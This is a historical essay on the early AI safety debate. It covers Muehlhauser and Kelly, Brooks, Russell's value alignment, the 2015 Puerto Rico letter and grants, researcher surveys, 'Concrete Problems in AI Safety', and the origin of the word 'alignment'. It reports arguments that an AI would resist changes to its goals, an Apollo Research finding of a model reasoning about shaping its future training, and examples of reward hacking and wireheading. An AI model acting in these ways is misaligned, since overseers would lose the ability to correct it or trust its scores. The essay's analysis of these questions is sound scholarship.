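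Muehlhauser also pointed to a 2013 survey that asked the most cited living AI scientists when they expected human-level AI, assuming that nothing badly disrupted scientific progress. The median answers were 2024 for a 10 per cent chance, 2050 for a 50 per cent chance and 2070 for a 90 per cent chance. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) explains that human-level meant able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The scientists also expected superintelligence to follow within a few decades.

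Muehlhauser said that he and Bostrom put more probability on later years than these scientists did. Bostrom had written in the book that there was more than a 10 per cent chance that such a machine would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, because AI researchers had usually underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world. So the best-known people warning about AI were less confident than the field's leaders that it was near, though many of their critics assumed the opposite. Muehlhauser wanted work to start early because he thought the safety problem might be harder than managing climate change. He expected it to need several decades of careful preparation, and only a handful of people were working on it.

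Forecasts are now much earlier. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote it thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, a much higher standard than the 2013 survey's typical worker. If the group is right, the scientists' middle date of 2050 was more than twenty years too late, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom adjusted it in the wrong direction.

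These are the views of one small group, which are a different kind of evidence from a survey of leading scientists. The group also relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at a single laboratory. Still, if its forecast is even roughly correct, safety research will have had about thirteen years instead of the several decades Muehlhauser thought it would need.

### Could people simply reprogram it?

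Kelly treated the remaining danger as an engineering problem. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted, and if one did, they would change its algorithm. Muehlhauser's counterexample was the firm Knight Capital, whose faulty trading software made millions of trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million, nearly bankrupting the company. Kelly was therefore wrong about past decisions, but the case is evidence only that a correction can come too late, because nothing in it suggests that the software resisted correction.

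The deeper disagreement was about whether an AI would let people change it. Kelly thought engineers were very unlikely to build a system that nobody could alter, since that would be impractical even for criminals. He also doubted that an AI would make itself unalterable, because he saw no advantage in it. He thought it might just as easily decide to let anyone modify it, or to merge with human will.

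Muehlhauser's third correction was that almost any AI would benefit from preventing changes to its goal because, like Omohundro's chess robot, it is more likely to reach that goal if nobody replaces it. The one exception he allowed was that an AI might accept changes from someone it strongly trusted to make them better than it could itself, but he did not think a superhuman AI would see people that way.

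Kelly had come close to this argument on his own. He noted that people cannot easily rewrite their own minds, suggested that this limit evolved because such changes were dangerous, and granted that AIs might need "the same self-protection". He and Muehlhauser disagreed mostly about how likely this was, and in 2014 neither had a machine to test it on.

Some evidence came in October 2026, when the safety lab Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Developers train language models like GLM-5.3 partly by having them attempt tasks and then adjusting them to make the better attempts more likely. A model's actions during training therefore affect how later versions behave, and a model that understood this could choose its answers to influence those versions. Apollo found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about this without being prompted.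 It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted it to have, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could also preserve bad goals.

This counts against Kelly on the point that puzzled him most. He could not see why an AI would care about its future programming, and here a model wrote down a reason. This is still far from a machine that locks people out, since the reasoning was rare and the model thought its developers shared the goals. The written reasoning may also not have determined the model's answer. The model may even have picked up the idea from people's many writings about AIs protecting their goals, although an imitated reason would have the same effect if the model acted on it.

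### Centuries or hours

Rodney Brooks, another commenter, was a roboticist who had helped create the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. Three days before Lanier's talk appeared, Brooks had published a long post on Robohub, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), telling people to relax. He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

Brooks knew in detail how little robots understood. A Roomba can detect dirt by the sound it makes and circles until the sound fades. It can't tell a person from a chair, and it doesn't know that houses exist or that its job is to clean them. Deep learning could teach a machine to pick out pictures of cats, he wrote, but not what a cat is, or that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander. He argued that a malevolent AI would need that kind of understanding, along with its own intentions, skilful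 hands and enough insight into human beings to outwit them. Faster computers alone would not provide these. As an example, he noted that people had been flying for more than a century before engineers got a winged machine to land on a branch, which they did by working out the mathematics of stalling.

He also cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and they tended to say it was 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. Brooks concluded that no one knows. Sotala replied in a comment that this was an odd reason to say human-level AI was centuries away, since ignorance should make people less confident that it is far off as well as that it is near. MIRI added that even if it were 200 years away, that would be little comfort if making it safe took 250.

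Stuart Russell's contribution to Edge, "Of Myths and Moonshine", answered Brooks with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from it as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, while crossing a London street. Brooks had suggested centuries, but Russell wrote that a discovery can come within hours of an expert calling it impossible.

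Brooks still expects a long wait. In a 2025 interview, quoted in merimerimeri's *best thing i read this week* (2025), he said that AGI could be 300 years away because researchers may be working with "the wrong kind of stuff". He compared them to Isaac Newton, who failed at alchemy because turning one element into another requires changing the nucleus, which nobody in his time knew existed. Brooks and Russell both drew on the history of the atom. Their examples show that experts may not be able to tell whether an answer is a day or centuries away, but they don't show when AI will arrive.

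Brooks's more specific claims are easier to judge. He wrote that deep learning does not help a machine explain how it knows something, or what would follow if it were false. Language models, which use deep learning, now do both, if unreliably. They will also readily explain why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander. Brooks could say that they have learned to perform without understanding. Edge's 2015 question on machines that think drew nearly 200 replies, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, and Brooks titled his "Mistaking Performance for Competence". But the danger Bostrom described depends on what a machine can do, so that defence is less reassuring than it was in 2014.

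### Russell's version of the problem

Russell agreed with the critics that many arguments for worrying about AI were unconvincing, especially those that applied Moore's law crudely or expected consciousness and evil intent to emerge on their own. He thought that many of the other contributors were replying to these arguments and ignoring the stronger ones from Omohundro and Bostrom. For Russell, the real concern was a machine that made very good decisions, as judged by the measure its designer had given it. He wrote that this measure might not match human values, which are very hard to specify, and that any sufficiently capable system would try to stay in existence and gather resources in order to succeed at its task.

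Russell explained the first difficulty mathematically. If a system controls *n* variables but its score depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program might run a factory, be scored on output and cost, and decide how much of the waste to treat before releasing it into a river. Treatment costs money and the river's condition doesn't affect the score, so the program sets treatment to zero. Russell compared this problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

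MIRI had described the same worry for years, but Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, put it in terms his colleagues already used. Researchers optimise functions every day, and many have seen a program exploit something they left out. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reposted much of the comment as a description of its own position.

Russell proposed changing the field's aim from building intelligence to building intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He called this the value alignment problem and thought that even fairly unintelligent systems would need a solution to it if they worked among people. He added that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which he thought would be neither feasible nor wise, but within ten years MIRI was calling for an international halt.

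### The translators

Lanier's most serious complaint about the myth was that it made AI look like an independent mind by hiding the people whose work it relied on. His example was translation. For three decades researchers had tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate between two languages using little more than their dictionaries. In the 1990s IBM and others succeeded by matching new sentences, phrase by phrase, against a huge collection of existing human translations. Because slang and the news change, companies had to keep collecting new examples from millions of translators, who did not know about it and were not paid, and whose incomes were falling. Lanier rejected the usual comparison with makers of buggy whips, whose product nobody needed once there were cars, because the new system still needed the translators.

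He anticipated the reply that they were paid in free services. He said that a musician who lives from gig to gig earns nothing on the day her child is sick, and that people invented savings, steady jobs and property to deal with this problem. He compared AI to a god for whom labourers build pyramids while the priests collect the benefits.

Muehlhauser, Russell and Kelly did not address the labour argument. Kelly did answer Lanier's complaint about the word "AI", saying that people stop calling a thing AI as soon as machines can do it. He also counted Lanier among those raising the alarm about AI, which was nearly the reverse of Lanier's position. The blogger Rick Searle addressed the labour argument that same month, writing on Utopia or Dystopia that companies had taken human intelligence and "repackaged" it as AI. He feared that this would weaken the middle class and strengthen an oligarchy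 long before any machine became truly intelligent.

The silence is understandable, because Lanier's point does not contradict Bostrom's. A company could fail to pay the people whose work its system depends on, and the system could still become dangerous. According to Utopia or Dystopia, Lanier even told *Vanity Fair* that human-like machines were likely by around 2100. His claim was about where people should direct their attention, and showing that the distant danger is real does not answer it. Muehlhauser did acknowledge wider concerns. He ended his reply with a passage he agreed with by another commenter, Pamela McCorduck, which raised the ethics of machines that care for frail old people or decide whom to kill in battle but did not mention pay.

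Today's language models depend on other people's work far more than the translation programs did. They learn from text that many millions of people wrote for other purposes, and most of those people have received nothing for it.

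## The Puerto Rico conference and its open letter, 2015

On 2 January 2015 about eighty people gathered in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a four-day conference on the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run organisation whose founders included Jaan Tallinn and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, hosted the event. People from both sides of the previous year's argument came, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Muehlhauser, the three founders of DeepMind, and the president of the main American AI society.

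The organisers gave AI researchers the leading role. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the money and organisational help came from Tallinn, the institute itself and the existential-risk centre at Cambridge. But nine of the eleven people on the scientific committee worked in AI, among them Stuart Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig. In 2012 Karnofsky had complained that few impressive people endorsed MIRI's views. Impressive people had now agreed to discuss those views, though they did not have to endorse them to attend.

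The organisers barred reporters and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. They wanted a candid discussion, and researchers had reason to be careful around the press after the headlines Musk and Hawking had made in 2014.

After a morning of overview talks, the programme had four long sessions, with free time on the beach in between. The first was about jobs and wages, and the second was about when and how human-level AI might arrive. The organisers asked speakers in the second session to leave the question of machines' goals for the third, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", the only one devoted to the fear that Bostrom's book had made famous. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in that session, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. The last session covered law and ethics, including who should pay when a self-driving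 car crashes.

### An earlier panel

Selman could compare the meeting with one he had helped run. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, with Selman as co-chair. Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the panel's 25 members. One group looked at distant outcomes, another at nearer problems such as privacy and malicious software, and a third at law and ethics.

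The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that the resemblance was limited, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem, while AI researchers were openly a little disappointed with their field's progress. The panel doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would occur. It suggested telling the public why scientists felt comfortable, but also wanted more research on how to predict and check the behaviour of complex systems.

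By 2015 many researchers felt differently. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the conference, Selman gave the main reason as machine perception, which was "starting to work (finally!)". For decades researchers had written programs that could plan and reason, but assumed that someone would supply a description of the surroundings. Now a machine could get that description from a camera, which made the older methods much more useful. Selman added that researchers who saw human-level AI approaching still disagreed about what to do.

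### A letter that almost anyone could sign

The conference produced a four-paragraph open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter describes the field's recent successes, suggests that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". It explains this phrase by saying that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

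Hardly anyone could object to the open letter. A programmer could read it as a call for fewer bugs, and an economist concerned about jobs could point to the word "beneficial". The letter says AI systems should do what people want, which to Yudkowsky was the whole problem of Friendly AI. It refers to the dangers only as "pitfalls" and does not mention extinction, superintelligence or unemployment.

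Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who feared for humanity's survival and people like Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought one-sided press coverage was giving the field a bad name. Etzioni signed it, as did Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hawking, Musk, and three of the best-known researchers in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER in Cambridge, reported more than 70 signatories on 11 January. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter (2015) in its winter issue, and they described themselves as engineers, philosophers, journalists, filmmakers and health-care workers as well as computer scientists. The counter on the Future of Life Institute's website later reached 11,251.

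The letter was so broad that a signature revealed almost nothing about what the signer feared. Within days Musk described it as "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", although the word "safety" does not appear in the letter.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), a call for grant applications issued the same month, was much blunter than the open letter. It warns that AI might replace people in the job market "and perhaps altogether", and calls the creation of human-level AI potentially the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last. LeCun and Etzioni had signed the letter but not this document. The institute was not being deceptive, since it published both texts openly, but the letter is weak evidence that the field had come to share Bostrom's view. The institute's 2023 letter made a specific request, a pause in training the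 largest models, and caused a bitter dispute.

### Short-term and long-term research

A longer document with the same title accompanied the letter. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) listed research they thought worth doing and divided it into short-term and long-term priorities.

The short-term half begins with economics and law. Its questions include which jobs machines will take first, whether changes to education, taxes or the minimum wage would help the people who lose them, and whether armies can use autonomous weapons lawfully. Russell and colleagues wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, the carmakers might face 20,000 lawsuits instead of thanks for the lives saved.

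Russell and colleagues then divided the computer science research into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means ensuring that a system that meets them doesn't still do something unwanted. Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means letting people correct it once it is running.

The difference between the first two is easiest to see in a formal proof. To verify a system, an engineer proves that if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. Even if the proof is correct, the system can still go wrong, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can meet this requirement by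 emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt repeatedly. The designer should have required a clean floor, but a proof could not have revealed the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

The long-term half uses the same four headings. Under control, the short-term problem is how a car should hand the steering back to its driver, and the long-term one is how to build a machine that does not resist being switched off. Validity covers both the vacuum cleaner and the difficulty of giving a powerful machine human values, and verification includes MIRI's problem of a machine that must trust its own successor. Russell and colleagues used "short-term" and "long-term" for easier and harder versions of the same problems, and they hoped that work on the first would help with the second. In later years "near-term" and "long-term" became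 labels for rival groups of people.

None of the headings covers unfair decisions by software, such as those of the mortgage algorithm that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had discussed. Race and gender come up once, in a remark about who might lose income to automation.

Russell and colleagues argued that a modest investment was justified because few researchers would confidently call the chance of very capable AI negligible, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. They did not claim that such AI was close. This is a good argument for spending something, but the comparison leaves out that an insurance policy certainly pays if the house burns, while safety research done decades early may turn out to be useless.

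They also quoted Horvitz on the possibility that people "could one day lose control of AI systems". His original wording was more guarded. In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 memo for a Stanford programme of AI studies, he had written that "some have speculated" about this, and that research might calm people's anxieties by showing that the outcomes they feared were infeasible. He and Russell could support the same study while expecting opposite findings.

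### What the first grants paid for

Musk announced on 15 January that he would give the institute $10 million for research. The first round of grants was to use about $6 million of it. Applicants could propose almost anything that would make AI more robust or beneficial, but the institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then.

Nearly 300 teams applied. In July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Three teams planned to have machines learn what people want by watching people's behaviour, the approach that Steinhardt had put to Yudkowsky in 2013. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received money to study how to keep a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon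 wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. The grants included $136,000 for a study of human control over weapons and $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

Thomas Dietterich, the AAAI president, won a grant to help learning systems notice when they are in a situation their designers never anticipated. He explained that early AI had dealt with worlds in which everything was known, and that from the 1980s researchers had used probability to handle things they knew they were uncertain about. He now wanted machines to be careful about things nobody had thought of.

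Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, supplied $1,186,000 of the total because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Dario Amodei advised it on the applications and joined the review panel. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) praised the winners but also described some problems. The institute had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning was underrepresented among the winning projects relative to its importance in the field. That was unlucky, since companies went on to build nearly all of today's most capable AI systems with deep learning.

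A year and a half later, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the winners had organised or attended 87 workshops. By then, Open Philanthropy had become more worried that researchers would relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. The letter made this easy because it suited nearly everyone. But the programme also gave academics a respectable reason to take up the subject, and Russell got similar language into a call for proposals from the National Science Foundation, which has far more money than the institute.

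### Dietterich and Horvitz

Dietterich and Horvitz signed the letter second and third, after Russell. Two weeks after its release they published their own view of the dangers, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which they later revised as *Rise of Concerns About AI*. They urged computer scientists to focus on five kinds of risk from systems people were already starting to rely on.

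1. **Bugs.** AI software has programming errors like any other software, and it is hard to guarantee the behaviour of a system that has learned from data. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested adding a second process that watches the first and steps in when it departs from the designer's intentions.
2. **Cyberattacks.** An attacker can break into an AI system, or can tamper with its training data so that it learns the wrong thing.
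3. **The "Sorcerer's Apprentice".** A passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles an hour. The machine has followed the instruction and ignored what the person meant.
4. **Shared autonomy.** Pilots have crashed after taking over from an autopilot because they had not been following closely enough to understand the situation. Drivers of partly automated cars could make the same mistake.
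5. **Socioeconomic effects.** Automation may be one reason why median wages have lagged behind economic output per person.

The third risk is the one that most concerned Bostrom and Russell. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that many stories about runaway superintelligence are variations on it, and they thought the answer was a machine that works out what people intend, checks whether most people would find the action reasonable, and asks when it is unsure. Today's language models can often work out what people intend, and few of them would take the airport request literally. But Bostrom argued that a machine may understand what people meant and still pursue something else. He was asking how anyone could be sure of having made a machine that behaves as Dietterich and Horvitz described.

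They judged the risk of losing control of AI to be "very small and far in the future", but they wanted computer scientists to keep studying it. They doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, though they allowed that a machine working on its own design might make "significant jumps". Their doubt came from computational complexity, the mathematical study of how much work a problem requires. Some problems become so much harder as they grow that even a vastly faster computer can solve only slightly larger versions. This is a reason to doubt that a machine could improve itself without limit, but a much weaker reason to think that improvement would stop near the human level, since the same mathematics applies to brains.

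Dietterich and Horvitz also pointed out that a system need not be intelligent to be dangerous. A fairly simple program could do great harm if somebody put it in charge of weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biological molecules and failed to supervise it. The four-step argument for worrying about superintelligence barely covered such programs.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought the long-term worry was a waste of time. In an interview that February, reproduced in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might become urgent if people colonised the planet, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away.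 He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had processed far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people did.

Ng was more worried about job losses. By 2017 he was saying that talk of evil AI was being used to "whitewash" that problem, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). In 2016 he had told a conference that he did not mind other people forming committees on killer robots, but "I don't want to be on it", Fortune (2016) reported. He had already served on one such committee, the 2008–2009 panel.

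Ng made the same mistake as several of the writers on Edge when he talked about machines turning evil or becoming conscious. But his main point, that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, does not depend on that mistake, and the insurance argument had not addressed it. Some of the grant winners were studying how machines could learn what people want, and companies now train language models on people's judgements, so there was useful work to do in 2015. Other funded projects were aimed at kinds of AI that nobody went on to build. Ng's dates now look wrong, because programs that learn from huge amounts of text translate very well without the change in approach that he expected human-level AI to need.

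### What researchers said in surveys

Etzioni also objected to the fear of superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him saying that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy", which is similar to Karnofsky's earlier point about tools and agents. In 2016 Etzioni tried to find out how many of his colleagues took the fear seriously.

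That March the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom it had honoured for long and important contributions to the field. It had one question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41 per cent. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Fellows | Share of replies |
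|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years away | 6 | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years away | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Russell had taken the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", and he was surprised to find himself counted among the unworried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, pointed out that Etzioni had asked about timing rather than danger. Someone can expect a disaster in forty years and still want to prevent it, as many people do with climate change. Bostrom had asked about danger in his 2013 survey of the most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per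 cent chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or catastrophic for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the question, and their criticism is enough to defeat Etzioni's conclusion. They were less careful with the numbers that supported their side, because "bad on balance" includes many outcomes less severe than extinction. One result of Etzioni's survey does bear on risk, since the quarter of fellows who answered "never" presumably did not fear superintelligence. In his reply that November, Etzioni stood by his data but apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

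The fellows were right that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would not arrive in the ten years to March 2026. Only six of the eighty expected it in the following fifteen years, but the AI Futures Project now gives roughly even odds of something close to it before 2028.

AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning researchers directly about the danger. It had received $49,310 from the institute's first grants, enough for about one part-time researcher. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad. Nearly half wanted more safety research, and 11 per cent thought the field already gave it too much priority. The group asked again in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part, and the median was still 5 per cent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per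 cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in such a survey, and nobody can reliably calculate the probabilities it asks for. The typical researcher thinks AI will probably not end in disaster, but puts the risk far above the level at which people insure their houses. Even with the survey's limits, these answers fit neither Etzioni's headline nor the idea that the field expects a catastrophe.

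## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the choice of a name, 2015–2020

In 2015 Andrew Ng said that he did not know how to work productively on the dangers of very advanced AI. In June 2016 six machine learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper described five ways in which an AI system might do harm by accident and, for each, suggested experiments that researchers could start straight away.

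Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. Some of them already knew the argument about superintelligence well. Amodei and Steinhardt had gone with Karnofsky to question Yudkowsky in 2013, and one of the grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference supported Christiano. In a blog post of the same title, Karnofsky (2016) described four of the six as friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. Despite this background, they built their paper around an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

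### The cleaning robot

Amodei explained why in a podcast that August, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He had built speech recognisers that worked almost as well as a person on clear, unaccented speech but terribly when there were accents or background noise. While he was at Google, the company's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas. He looked for research on failures like these and found it scattered among largely unrelated papers. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he thought researchers should stick for now to the kinds of systems people were building. He wanted to work in the "middle space" between the two.

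Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that a badly designed AI system may produce. They sorted accidents into three groups by where the design goes wrong. In the first, the designer gives the system the wrong objective. In the second, the designer knows the right objective but finds it impractical to evaluate often. In the third, the objective is fine, but the system does harm because it is still learning or has learned from the wrong data.

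**Side effects** come from a wrong objective. Suppose the robot earns points only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the vase is worth no points. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot could break.

The designer could instead subtract points for any change to the room, measured as the distance between its present state and its starting state. But then the robot has a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room. A better comparison is with how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, though "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying something heavy.

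Another idea was to penalise the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. One existing measure of influence is how precisely an agent can control what happens next, expressed in bits. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty might even lead the robot to smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

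**Reward hacking** means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If the robot earns points for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. A designer might notice that the robot uses bleach in proportion to how much it cleans, and so reward it for using bleach. The robot can then pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach case is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people use it as a target.

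Amodei and colleagues thought careless design was only one cause of such failures. A robot can observe the office only through its camera, so a designer usually ends up rewarding it for what the camera shows. They also gave a real example, in which engineers used a program that imitates evolution to design a circuit that would keep time. The program produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer, so the circuit kept time only because the computer was there. Some of the obvious remedies are weak. A cap on the total reward, for example, would remove the incentive to chase enormous scores, but the robot could still reach the cap with its camera covered.

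**Scalable oversight** is the problem of supervising a system when its objective takes too much time or effort to check often. The best reward for the cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after inspecting its work for a few hours. Nobody will do that thousands of times, so the designer uses something quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which again gives the robot a reason to hide the dirt. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving the robot the true reward on only a small share of its attempts and having it learn to predict the reward on the others. As a first test, they proposed showing a program its reward a random 10 per cent of the time on a simple task, such as balancing a pole, to see whether it could learn nearly as quickly as if it always saw the reward.

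This is close to how companies later trained language models. People judge a limited number of answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the predictions serve as the reward. This method made the models far more useful, but a model can still learn to give answers that people approve of but should not, as Yudkowsky had warned in 2013.

The last two problems arise from learning. **Safe exploration** means trying new actions without taking dangerous ones. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, for example, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues also asked whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. **Distributional shift** occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from. A robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. The systems of 2016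 were often confident when they were wrong, so Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that could recognize when they faced conditions they had not been trained to handle.

### What the authors set aside

Olah (2016) announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in the post *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper says that a useful discussion of accidents need not involve extreme scenarios, and gives superintelligence as an example of one. It covers the work of MIRI and Bostrom's institute in one paragraph, under the heading "Futurist Community".

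Several of the paper's ideas nevertheless came from that community. Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute, had written in 2012 about machines with low impact. "Concrete Problems" also discusses "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with whatever calculates its reward, and notes in passing that if a person is involved in giving the reward, the agent might have a reason "to coerce or harm them". This is much the same fear as Omohundro's and Bostrom's, but a reader who thought superintelligence was nonsense could still accept it, because it was presented as a technical remark about reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward.

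Amodei and colleagues listed fairness with privacy, security, misuse, transparency and economic policy as related problems. They called work on these problems urgent and promising, but left it to others. However, their definition of an accident does not exclude unfairness. It would cover the biased mortgage algorithm that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described, as well as the gorilla labels, which Amodei gave as one of his reasons for taking up safety. They had reason to keep the paper short, since other researchers were already writing about discrimination, but a reader could easily come away thinking that fairness was a separate subject.

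These omissions made the paper much easier for machine learning researchers to accept. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched all four of the White House's symposia on AI that summer and noticed that speakers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues and wanted nothing to do with superintelligence, but then described their own research in terms of control, transparency and bias. Such people could work on safe exploration without an opinion about superintelligence. MIRI had hoped in 2013 to attract mathematicians in the same way, but its theorems were about a kind of machine that did not exist. The problems in the 2016 paper were about systems that its readers were already training, and many of the proposed experiments needed only a video game or a simple simulation.

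In a summary for the Future of Life Institute two years after the paper appeared, Sodhani (2018) still considered it one of the most important pieces on AI safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the paper's cleaning robot to introduce the subject, and adds that a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues treated safety more broadly, to include monitoring AI systems and their effects on society as a whole.

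### How "alignment" came into use

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" helped establish "AI safety" as the name of a research field. Meanwhile, the people who had once said "Friendly AI" had begun to say "alignment" instead.

MIRI's draft technical research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a later comparison by MIRI's Rob Bensinger in the online discussion *When was the term “AI alignment” coined?* MIRI announced the finished agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). It called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Stuart Russell also wrote about the "value alignment problem" in a comment on Edge that November.

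Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the word "alignment" to MIRI before anyone used it publicly. Another contributor to the same discussion asked Russell about this at an event, and reported that Russell said he had not coined the term. Both may be right, since Russell could have suggested a term that someone else had coined. *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*, a LessWrong discussion, mentions a rarely cited 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter, though it is unclear whether Russell had read it. The term was still new to most people in April 2015, when the interviewer for Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* had to ask Russell what "provably aligned" meant.

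Russell and MIRI meant slightly different things by "alignment". MIRI left out the word "value" because it did not want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. Its agenda also included making a machine cooperate with programmers who were still correcting their mistakes.

Christiano's meaning was narrower than MIRI's. He used "alignment" in 2016 but still preferred "AI control", which was also the name of his blog. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he co-wrote, cited the blog under that name. Within the next two years he renamed it "AI Alignment". He later called his version "intent alignment", and told the AI risk podcast AXRP in 2021 that it meant an AI "trying to do what you want it to do". An AI that sincerely tries to help but makes a terrible mistake is aligned by this definition, though it might not be by MIRI's 2014 definition, which required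 a system to pursue beneficial goals reliably.

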